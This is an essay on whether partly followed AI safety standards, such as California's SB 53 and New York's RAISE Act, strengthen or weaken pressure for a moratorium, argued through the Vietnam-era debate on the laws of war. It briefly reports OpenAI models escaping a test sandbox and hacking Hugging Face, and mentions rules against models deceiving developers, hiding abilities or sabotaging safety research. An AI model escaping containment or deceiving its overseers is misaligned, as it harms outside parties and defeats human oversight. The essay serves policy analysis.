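# Imperfect and partly followed AI safety standards: do they reduce or strengthen pressure for a moratorium?

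## What the standards and the proposed moratoriums require

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. People who think this work is dangerous have mostly asked for safety standards or a moratorium, and many want both. Safety standards are stated rules on how developers build, test, secure or release frontier AI. A company, a group of companies or a government may set them. A moratorium is a binding halt to the work for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. People who want these measures disagree about whether standards that companies follow only some of the time make a moratorium more or less likely.

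In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, disagreed about what the company's own published safety policy required. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first to reach the policy's "high" risk level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the policy called for safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for autonomy, so it had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. OpenAI said it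 had followed the rest of its testing and governance process in full.

The quarrel mattered because a California law, SB 53, had just made such policies binding on the companies that write them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A campaigner who wants frontier development stopped altogether might welcome SB 53 because without it OpenAI could break the promise on its website without a state penalty, or might denounce it because it lets a company write its own rules, arguably miss some of them, and still tell reporters it is "confident in our compliance".

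A standard like this can fall short in coverage, the share of the dangerous activity it applies to, or in compliance, the share of covered cases in which developers follow it. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about compliance. An incident five months later showed a gap in coverage. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

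A partial standard has incomplete coverage, incomplete compliance or both. For example, if a rule applied to 60% of dangerous work and developers followed it in 70% of those cases, it would be followed in 42% of dangerous work. That figure would overstate the protection if the gaps were where the danger is greatest. Every AI standard described below is partial, and researchers have begun to measure by how much.

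A halt by one company, or for a short time, is a "pause", while "moratorium" implies that developers have no choice. American politicians have also used "moratorium" for a ban on state AI laws, which is close to the opposite. The Senate rejected such a ban 99 to 1 in July 2025. Pressure for a moratorium is the public, political, legal and internal company demand that makes one more likely.

### The standards in late 2026

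The oldest current standards are frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which companies publish which AI capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A framework usually sets thresholds for increasingly dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. It also describes how the company will test whether a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards must be ready if it has. Each framework binds only the company that wrote it. The company's own staff do most of the checking, sometimes with outside evaluators the company picks. The company can also rewrite its framework, and several companies have done so, weakening earlier promises to pause.

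In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would judge a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. That commitment is strong as written, but the companies choose the thresholds themselves, no inspector is responsible for checking them, and the only penalty for a breach is damage to the company's reputation.

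SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 and made part of this voluntary practice law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the enacted text, which applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply, how they protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how they manage the risks of using their models internally. The framework covers "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, because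 a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or crimes without supervision, or escapes control.

The legislature set no minimum for the thresholds or the safeguards, so a company can comply by following a lax framework. It may also loosen a strict one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it must follow the framework it has published, and the law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

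Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exception as covering the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability at the time. A lawyer might argue that the exception doesn't apply, since a test of hacking is not a test of deceiving one's developer, but a reporting rule that leaves this open to dispute after an actual break-in has a gap.

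No one routinely inspects the developers. The Office of Emergency Services receives their incident reports and regular summaries of risk from internal use, but these are exempt from public-records requests. The public will see only an anonymized yearly digest, starting in 2027. In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class and a far smaller share for OpenAI.

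California can also use laws other than SB 53. In November 2026, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the general statutes behind those claims. SB 53 leaves those statutes in force because its duties are in addition to any under other law.

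SB 53 is therefore weak as a set of limits. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend it in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as a way to produce evidence about AI risks so that later laws can be better targeted. They call it a critical first step and say it should not be the last.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's computing and revenue thresholds, its framework duty and its definition of a critical safety incident, including the gap in that definition. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

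The differences are mostly in oversight. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one has occurred. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, receives the reports and may write further rules. No large developer may build or run a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and unlike a safety license, it involves no test of whether the model is safe. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

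Illinois requires an audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't apply until January 1, 2028, a long delay given how fast frontier AI develops.

The European Union's binding rules are in the AI Act. Companies can show that they meet them by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signatories must keep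 a safety framework, assess a model before release, bring in independent evaluators in many cases, and send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

A company that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the act in some other way. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask a provider to withdraw it. The act's timetable also gave it the power to impose fines from August 2, 2026. These can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than under any of the other standards. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

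The American laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, could become one. Its original text would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Since the Democrats won Congress in November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has been rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. She may go ahead without the bill's Republican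 co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### The proposed moratoriums

The best-known and mildest proposal came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Research and products below that level could continue. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter set no test that the protocols had to pass before training resumed. It called for a voluntary pause first, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies continued training.

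The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, reverses that order. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would have no end date and would lift only after "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", together with strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research. The one-sentence statement does not specify which training runs count as developing superintelligence, so a company could sign it in good conscience and still train its next model, on the ground that the model will not be superintelligent.

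Proposals for an international halt set limits that inspectors could check. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, asks governments to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, partly by banning AI systems that improve other AI systems and requiring licenses for the largest training runs. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, which the United States and China would lead, members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence, and gather AI chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. The ban would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. The treaty's computing limit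 is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so it would forbid many training runs that SB 53 does not cover.

By early December 2026 no government had adopted any of these. Several nonprofits are instead seeking a halt in court through the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which they filed against five developers in November.

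Standards and moratoriums can overlap. The Seoul signatories promised to stop in extreme cases. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on November 18, 2026 that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. These are still proposals. If the legislature enacted the cap and set it at zero, California's safety standards would include a moratorium on one kind of frontier work.

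The campaigner in the GPT-5.3-Codex case therefore has to ask whether a partial standard reduces harm while frontier development continues, and whether it changes the chance that development stops. A standard that reduces harm can also make a stop less likely. New York's 72-hour rule, for example, might help catch a dangerous model early, and that success might persuade legislators that the problem is under control. A framework that prevents no harm might still add to the pressure for a stop, because it gives the public a written promise to cite when a company breaks it.

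## The argument from the laws of war

In 1970 and 1971, lawyers and philosophers argued over both of the campaigner's questions, but about the Vietnam War rather than frontier AI. The standards in dispute were the laws of war, the treaties and customs that limit how armies fight. They protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians, and ban some weapons. Separate rules cover whether a state may go to war at all. Armies often break the laws of war, and Americans who wanted their country out of Vietnam had to decide whether enforcing those laws was worth the effort.

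### Taylor's defense of often-broken rules

Telford Taylor, a law professor at Columbia University, had been the chief American prosecutor at the Nuremberg trials that followed the trial of the top Nazi leaders. His book *Nuremberg and Vietnam* came out in November 1970, while the Army was trying Lieutenant William Calley for murdering villagers at My Lai. Taylor concluded that some American conduct in Vietnam broke the rules that the Allies had enforced against Germany. He also had to explain why anyone should enforce rules that every side breaks.

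Taylor conceded that armies often violate or ignore the rules, but argued that they follow enough of them often enough to leave humanity much better off. His main evidence was the treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom quoted the passage in his June 1971 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. In Western Europe and Africa, captors generally complied with the Hague and Geneva conventions, and millions of French, British, German and Italian soldiers went home at the end of the war. On the eastern front, German and Russian prisoners died by the millions, though many survived. In Vietnam, both sides gave critics much to object to, but many prisoners were at least alive, which Taylor attributed to a reluctance to break the rules too openly. He made the same point about military hospitals, which he said "would be bombed all of the time instead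 of some of the time" if nobody thought it wrong to bomb them.

In the hospital example, Taylor compared a war in which a rule is poorly followed with the same war without the rule. By that comparison, a rule that saves anyone is probably worth having. But the comparison leaves out any effect of the rule on how many wars there are or how long they last.

The contrast in how prisoners fared on the two fronts is decent but not conclusive evidence that rules save lives within a war. It fits Taylor's claim, since the Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 Geneva convention on prisoners, but it also fits a different explanation. The German government treated the war in the east as a war of racial extermination and would probably have starved Soviet prisoners under any treaty.

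For Taylor's purposes, it was enough that armies complied, whether soldiers feared punishment, thought the rules worth respecting, or hoped the enemy would treat their captured comrades the same way. Anyone who applies the argument to a different activity has to consider these motives, because some of them may be missing there.

Taylor also argued that the laws of war matter for the soldiers themselves. War obliges a soldier to kill for reasons of state, but it does not permit him to kill out of revenge or cruelty. Taylor thought that soldiers who learn to tell necessary killing from needless killing keep that sense when they come home, and that without the training many would return as "potential murderers". He worried about the effect on civilians too, because the reaction to My Lai suggested that people were already hard to shock, and he expected them to become even less sensitive if the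 world gave up on limiting war.

### Wasserstrom's objection

Wasserstrom granted that the rules save some lives. He wrote that if punishing Calley would stop other soldiers from shooting unarmed civilians, that was a good reason to do it. He called the argument from lives saved "both sound and deceptive", because it didn't settle where people who hated the war should put their energy.

His case starts from how much the laws of war allow, at least in Taylor's account. A soldier may kill an enemy who is asleep and unarmed. An air force may bomb a city knowing that many or most of the dead will be children, women and old people. An army may use thermonuclear weapons but not bullets filled with glass. It may not kill prisoners unless "military necessity" requires it. The rules forbid roughly the cruelty that doesn't help an army win, and an army could follow all of them while doing most of the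 killing it would have done anyway.

Wasserstrom then asked what would happen if the United States obeyed. The result would be a "slightly sanitized war", and he thought it could enormously increase the public's tolerance of the slaughter that remained. Arguments of this kind, in which partial rules make a harmful activity more tolerable and so help it to continue, go by the name of the counsels-of-desperation objection here. The name is only a label, and Wasserstrom did not use the phrase in the review. Spelled out, the objection has four steps:

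1. The rules leave most of the harm lawful.
2. People find a war more acceptable when the army fights it within the rules.
3. That acceptance helps the war to continue, or makes the next one easier to start.
4. The extra deaths outnumber the lives that the rules save.

Most of the review is about how much harm the rules leave lawful. Wasserstrom presented the rise in tolerance as a risk and said people would die as a result, but he didn't estimate how many. He also wavered about how certain the risk was, and his weaker claim is the one worth taking seriously. He wrote in one sentence that attention to the laws of war "inevitably and necessarily" legitimizes indefensible behavior, and in the next that a sanitized war "could" make people more tolerant.

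He also complained that concentrating on war crimes can divert attention from the wrong of going to war. The Nuremberg prosecutors had also charged the Nazi leaders with crimes against peace, meaning the planning and waging of aggressive war. Someone who concentrates on war crimes asks how "our" soldiers are treating "their" soldiers and civilians, and may stop asking why it is wrong to be fighting at all. Blame then falls on lieutenants instead of the leaders who sent them. Because critics of a war have limited time and public attention, this could happen even if none of them becomes more tolerant of it.

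Wasserstrom's objection is about *scrupulous* adherence to lax rules, a detail that later uses of it tend to omit. Frequent violations would spoil the sanitizing effect, provided the public heard about them. My Lai horrified people partly because it was a crime by the Army's own standards. So the objection is strongest against a partial standard that prohibits too little but is followed, and much weaker against one that is strict but that armies visibly break.

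### How much the laws of war really allow

Terry Nardin (1974), in *The Laws of War and Moral Judgment*, replied that Wasserstrom had the law wrong because he had relied on Taylor's account of it. Taylor thought that military necessity could override nearly any rule. His example was a small detachment on a special mission that takes prisoners and cannot spare men to guard them. The commander has the prisoners shot, and Taylor knew of no court that had been asked to rule this a crime.

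Nardin defended a narrower reading, in which a commander can plead necessity only where a treaty allows it. The Hague Convention of 1907 lets an army destroy enemy property when the necessities of war demand it. Other articles contain no such exception, and Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions bans murder and torture of captives "at any time and in any place whatsoever". If necessity were always an excuse, the drafters would have had no reason to write it into only some articles.

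The Army's manual supports Nardin. Solf (1972), an Army lawyer, cited the 1956 edition in *A Response to Telford Taylor's Nuremberg and Vietnam*. It forbids a commander to kill prisoners, even for self-preservation or on a commando raid. Solf added that killing a disarmed man is never necessary, because the unit can destroy his weapons and leave him tied up where his friends will find him.

Taylor had also claimed that a rule lapses once both sides break it, and used the submarine war as his example. A 1930 treaty forbade warships to sink a merchant ship before they had put its crew and passengers somewhere safe. Surfacing to do this became close to suicidal for submarines, and the British and Americans ignored the rule as the Germans did. But Marshall Cohen (1971), in *Taylor's Conception of the Laws of War*, pointed out that the Nuremberg judges upheld the rule, writing that a submarine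 commander who cannot rescue the crew must let the ship pass. The judges did not add to Admiral Dönitz's sentence for breaking the rule, since the Allies had done the same, but they still treated his conduct as a breach.

So some of the rules do forbid things that would help an army win, and Wasserstrom was wrong about prisoners. His argument about bombing was stronger. Solf, writing to defend the Army, said that the law gave only rudimentary protection to civilians caught in crossfire. Nardin answered that bombing was poorly regulated rather than permitted, and that the British raids on residential districts of German cities could well count as war crimes. Perhaps they could, but nobody stood trial for them. Chomsky, in *The Rule of Force in International Affairs*, concluded from such cases that a war crime was in practice an act that the defeated side had committed and the victors had not.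 The law was weakest where most of the harm occurred, since bombing surely killed far more people in Vietnam than the shooting of prisoners did.

Cohen shared Nardin's view of the law and thought the laws of war worth keeping and refining. But he also thought rules could do harm while saving lives. They might save soldiers at the expense of civilians, or lead people to think the bombing of Hiroshima was acceptable because it was legal. A count of lives saved would then be misleading, because the rules may also have added to the deaths and shifted them onto the wrong people. Cohen argued that people take a rule as a guide to what is wrong, so teaching it more widely makes things worse if it draws the line in the wrong place.

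Cohen turned this against Taylor's claim about returning soldiers. A civilian, he argued, has no use for the distinction between military and nonmilitary killing. A soldier taught the laws of war as Taylor describes them would learn that killing innocent people on purpose may be "necessary" and even legal. Cohen thought this lesson, if it had any effect, could only make a veteran more dangerous. Nobody in this exchange offered data on veterans, though a researcher could study the question by comparing crime among veterans who had different training.

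Nardin thought that both men were wrong to expect the laws of war to match a moral code, because they are a legal one. Their value is that nearly every state has accepted them, with reservations, as a common standard for judging what armies do. A critic may have better principles, but they are private, and a government can ignore them. For the same reason, many reformers preferred to add to the existing patchwork of rules rather than negotiate a new code, since they might lose the standards they already had. Nardin allowed that some imaginable rules would be so depraved that consenting to them would do more harm than a common standard would do good. He also admitted that states interpret the rules for themselves, which removes much of the benefit. Both concessions matter for any industry that helps to write its own rules.

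### Whether restraint saves lives overall

Wasserstrom's objection depends on several claims about what would have happened otherwise. Nardin's other criticism was that nobody had adequately defended these claims with evidence, and that for some of them nobody could. He was still willing to treat the objection as a warning.

The charge applies to Taylor as well, since nobody has observed a war in which bombing hospitals was considered acceptable. But Taylor's claim is easier to test. A historian can compare prison camps, fronts and armies, and can often see whether an officer spared a captive because of a rule. To test Wasserstrom's claim, the historian would need to know how the American public would have felt about a more or less brutal Vietnam War, and how the government would have responded.

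Large-scale figures don't settle whether the rules work either. David Luban's *War Crimes* (2008) reported that civilians made up less than 10 percent of casualties in the First World War, 50 percent in the Second and 90 percent in contemporary African conflicts. The law protecting civilians grew a great deal over the same period. But the kind of war also changed, from battles between armies on open ground to fighting in and around towns, and the civilian share can rise because fewer soldiers die. The trend is therefore weaker evidence against Taylor than it looks, though it does show that more law has not been enough to keep civilians safe.

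An older argument against restraint is that harsh wars are short and short wars are kinder. *The pseudo-kindness of wartime lawbreakers* (Hayashi, 2025) traces its history. Francis Lieber wrote "Sharp wars are brief" into the code of conduct he drafted for the Union Army in 1863. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, called a speedy end the greatest kindness in war. Defenders of the atomic bombing of Japan made much the same argument. Like Wasserstrom, they all thought restraint could lead to more deaths than it prevented, but their reason was that it delays victory, while he feared that it quiets opposition at home.

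Both versions work only if rules prolong a war enough to outweigh the deaths they prevent each year. If rules cut yearly deaths by a fifth, the war has to last more than a quarter longer before it kills more people than it would have without them. If they cut yearly deaths by half, it has to last more than twice as long. Both versions therefore need evidence that rules make wars much longer.

Hayashi tested the claim that harsh wars are short against Moltke's own war. The Prussians captured the French emperor at Sedan in September 1870, two months into the fighting. The French responded by forming a new government and sending out irregular fighters, and the Prussians burned villages and killed male residents in reprisal. The fighting grew more savage and went on for months. The Prussians shelled Paris in January 1871, but the city fell because of a failed breakout, a botched uprising and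 the prospect of running out of food. Hayashi argues that a brutal army controls how much violence it inflicts but not the enemy's will to resist. This case is enough to refute a general law that harsh wars are short. It doesn't show what harshness does on average, since Hayashi chose cases to rebut the claim rather than sampling wars.

Luban saw no reason to believe that brutality shortens wars, except the word of people who defend it. He noted that some historians think Japan would have surrendered very soon without the atomic bombs. He also argued that if the aim is only to minimize deaths, refusing to fight works better than fighting harder.

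### Whether restraint keeps wars going

Luban's own view, which he called practical humanitarianism, is that the laws of war exist to reduce the horrors of war as far as possible, "given that wars will continue to be fought". The laws consist of whatever limits reformers can get fighters to accept. Henri Dunant founded the Red Cross movement after seeing the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, and Lieber had fought at Waterloo, so Luban didn't think these reformers romanticized war. A pacifist can hold the same view and work to abolish war while trying to keep prisoners alive.

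Practical humanitarianism also explains why good rules may depart from morality. Luban borrowed an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. Soldiers who fight for an aggressor do wrong when they kill defenders, but punishing them as murderers would make soldiers on every side less willing to surrender, because they would fear that the victor would declare their cause unjust. Treating both sides' soldiers alike is the morally worse rule, but it probably ends wars sooner.

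Luban's argument depends on taking it as given that there will be wars, and asking how to make them less terrible. Wasserstrom thought that how people fight a war affects whether they keep fighting it. If he is right, practical humanitarianism leaves out a harm, which is that the rules can help keep a war going. If wars continue regardless of the rules, that harm doesn't arise, and the only question is whether the rules make wars less terrible. Luban concludes only that people should embrace and enforce the laws of war if those laws can scale back its horrors.

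The United Nations once acted much as Wasserstrom's objection recommends. According to Nardin, it deliberately declined to develop the laws of war after 1945. The official argument was that the UN Charter had made aggression unlawful, so an aggressor should have no legal rights in battle. Nardin saw an underlying fear that discussing rules for war would make war look legitimate and perhaps more likely. In 1966 the drafters of a major human rights treaty still wrote "public emergency" to avoid the word "war". States did agree on the Geneva Conventions in 1949, but the Red Cross got little help in developing the law further, and respect for it eroded. Wars continued, including the one in Vietnam. Two decades of holding back on rules produced no visible progress toward abolishing war, but this is a single case with no comparison, and a different policy might have led to even more wars.

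The legal legacy of Vietnam gives some support to the diversion argument. Heller and Moyn, in *The Vietnam War and International Law*, credit the war with the largest substantive development of the laws of war since the Geneva Conventions. A war that many Americans thought wrong to fight at all led to new rules about how to fight, which is the kind of outcome Wasserstrom feared. But rules that resulted from the war can't show that talk of war crimes prolonged it. News of My Lai broke in November 1969, and the United States withdrew its troops over the next few years.

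Taylor himself is a mixed case. N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. involvement “immoral”*, a November 1970 article on his book, reported that he thought the war so immoral that no American should have to serve in it against his will. His concern with war crimes had not distracted him from the war itself. As a lawyer, though, he set aside the charge that the United States was guilty of aggression, because he doubted that a court could decide it while the evidence lay in secret files that Washington would not hand over. Chomsky thought Taylor exaggerated the problem, and noted that the Pentagon Papers, which newspapers published in 1971, had since exposed a good deal of American planning. I expect similar choices wherever lawyers are involved, since it is easier to prove that someone broke a rule than that the whole enterprise was wrong.

 

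Samuel Moyn, a historian and legal scholar, revived Wasserstrom's argument in *Humane* (2021), a book about America's wars after September 11, 2001. Moyn observed that these wars had become nearly free of risk for one side, and that the United States took unprecedented care over whom it killed. In a passage that Hayashi quotes, he wrote that American operations had become larger in scope and "perpetual in time by virtue of these very facts". One of his cases is the Obama administration, whose lawyers presented targeted killing as humane and lawful while stretching a 2001 authorization to cover groups that did not exist when Congress passed it. Modern War Institute's review, *Samuel Moyn, Humane*, interprets the book as concluding that less cruel fighting has made war more common and longer.

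Moyn's causal claim combines two changes that happened together, the adoption of humane rules and the fall in American casualties. Drones and a small professional army kept American deaths low, and a public may tolerate a war for that reason alone, however the army treats the enemy. To show that humane rules prolonged these wars, Moyn would have to separate their effect from that of low casualties, but in this passage Moyn attributes the result to both.

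Moyn is clearer about timing. In a reply to the historian John Witt in Lawfare, he wrote that states and armies used to mostly disregard the laws of war, even where the laws applied, but no longer do. This conflicts with Taylor's view that armies had followed the rules often enough by 1945 to save millions. It also fits Wasserstrom's original worry, since in Moyn's account the trouble came once armies began to comply.

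Critics of *Humane* have questioned what would replace humane war. Moyn hopes for a lasting peace, but *How Humane Wars are Inhumane*, a review in The National Interest, considers a return to less humane war far more likely than abolition. It also complains that Moyn has no good answer to the philosopher Michael Walzer, who suspected that ungoverned violence, more than regulated violence, would make war nearly impossible to criticize. If Walzer is right, the rules help opponents of war by giving them terms in which to object. *Polemical Pacifism*, in Just Security, treats the book as a political project and quotes Moyn's remark that he has never written history as anything but "politics by other means". Moyn could still be right about causes, but the remark is a reason to want evidence that he didn't select.

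### What would have to be true of AI

Taylor's argument applies most easily to frontier AI if development will continue whatever the rules are. People have failed to abolish war for as long as there have been states, so a humanitarian who works on prison camps gives up very little chance of abolition. Nobody has tried to enforce a halt to frontier AI. It might be much easier than ending war, because only a few companies train the largest models and they need enormous numbers of chips, which inspectors could in principle count. But rivalry between companies and between governments might make it nearly as hard. The more realistic a halt is, the more harm a standard could do by making it less likely.

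The argument also requires the harms to be similar. A prisoner protected by a rule survives even if the next one is killed, so each act of compliance does some good. That may not be true of AI dangers where a single failure is enough to cause the full harm.

Armies also have a reason to comply that AI companies mostly lack. An army that shoots its prisoners puts its own captured soldiers at risk, whereas skipping a safety test exposes none of a company's staff to retaliation by a competitor and may gain the company a few weeks on that competitor. Companies' remaining reasons to comply are fear of punishment and the conviction of their staff. The fines under California's SB 53 are trivial for a large developer, so compliance probably has to depend mostly on conviction.

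Wasserstrom's complaint about how much the rules allow fits SB 53 better than it fit the Geneva Conventions. The conventions contain some absolute bans, which no commander can waive, while SB 53 lets each company set its own limits and loosen them later. The European Union's rules come closer than SB 53 to setting a real limit.

Cohen's worry about misplaced lines has a counterpart in AI safety too. Engineers who work every day with SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties might come to think of 50 as the point where harm starts to matter. They might also see it only as a reporting threshold, and it would not be hard to ask them which view they hold.

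It is also easier to study whether AI rules make the public more tolerant of frontier development than to study the same question about Vietnam, because researchers can run experiments on public support while the choice is still open. They should test Walzer's suspicion as well as Wasserstrom's. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its word over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published a policy.

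How standards affect pressure for a moratorium depends heavily on whether people find out about violations. Americans learned of My Lai, which made it harder to think of the war as clean. SB 53 keeps companies' incident reports confidential, apart from the yearly digest. A company that broke its framework without anyone outside noticing would look as responsible as one that followed it. The public would then have the false comfort that Wasserstrom feared, without the saved lives that Taylor cited as the compensating benefit.

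## When partly followed rules reduce harm and when they increase it

Taylor and Wasserstrom agreed that often-broken rules save some lives during a war, but the same may not be true of AI standards. Some partial standards remove a predictable share of the harm. Others leave most of the remaining danger with the one company that ignores them, and a few could make AI products less safe than no rule at all. A standard's effect depends on how the harm happens and how people change their behavior once the standard exists.

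### Harms that add up

Each AI-written scam costs its own victim money, so stopping one reduces the total harm regardless of what happens with the others. For harms that add up this way, a rule with coverage v and compliance c removes a share v × c × e of the total, where effectiveness e is the share of the harm that the rule prevents when developers follow it.

With 60% coverage, 70% compliance and 50% effectiveness, a rule prevents 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21% of all scams. Halving compliance would halve the benefit to 10.5%, but the rule would still prevent some scams at any level of compliance above zero.

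Taylor's prisoners of war fit this formula well, because the rule can protect prisoners in one camp even if other camps break it. For example, an army might hold 100,000 prisoners and let 40,000 of them die if there were no rule. If the rule covers all of them but camp commanders follow it for only half, and it prevents nine-tenths of the deaths where they follow it, it saves 18,000 people. Critics would be right that the army broke the rule for half its prisoners, but that would not be a reason to drop it.

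The rule prevents less harm if most of the harm comes from activity where developers don't follow it. If scammers mostly use other companies' models, so that the activity in which developers follow the rule produces only a tenth of the scams, the rule prevents 5% of scams instead of 21%. The benefit is also smaller if some companies would have taken the same precautions anyway. Their compliance raises the rate measured in a survey, but the rule didn't cause it, so it shouldn't count toward e.

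Raising compliance can also make rules less effective, especially when companies write their own. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) writes that a law requiring companies to publish and follow safety frameworks may make them safer, or may lead them to publish toothless frameworks to avoid being bound. Suppose a company's voluntary framework would prevent 60% of some harm, and the company follows it half the time, preventing 30%. When a law makes the framework binding, the company replaces it with one that prevents only 20% of the harm and follows it every time. Protection has fallen by a third even though compliance has doubled. California's SB 53 allows such a rewrite. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also checks what the frameworks require.

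### Risks where one failure is enough

Some of the most feared dangers of frontier AI don't add up in this way. If an AI system permanently escapes human control, or helps someone release an engineered virus that starts a pandemic, a single failure at a single company could do the full damage. Mathematically, a standard can still have value against these dangers even if some companies don't follow it.

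In an invented case, five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all five get through the year without one is 0.98^5, or 90.4%, so the chance of a catastrophe is 9.6%. If four of them follow a standard that cuts each one's yearly risk to 0.2%, the chance of a catastrophe that year falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.998^4, or 2.8%. Over ten years, it falls from about 64% to about 25%.

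So the standard helps a great deal even though one company ignores it. But that company accounts for about 72% of the remaining risk. If the other four became perfectly safe, the ten-year risk would still be 18%. Bringing the fifth company up to the existing standard instead would lower the risk to just under 10%. A regulator should probably focus on the holdout before making the rules stricter for everyone else.

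| Companies that follow the standard | Chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 10% |

The fifth company to comply lowers the ten-year risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as the first. With scams, each of five equal companies would reduce the harm by the same amount. Here a company's caution matters only if none of the others causes the catastrophe, so it lowers the risk more when the others are cautious too. Unlike in the prison camps, the caution of four companies saves nobody if the fifth causes the catastrophe within the decade.

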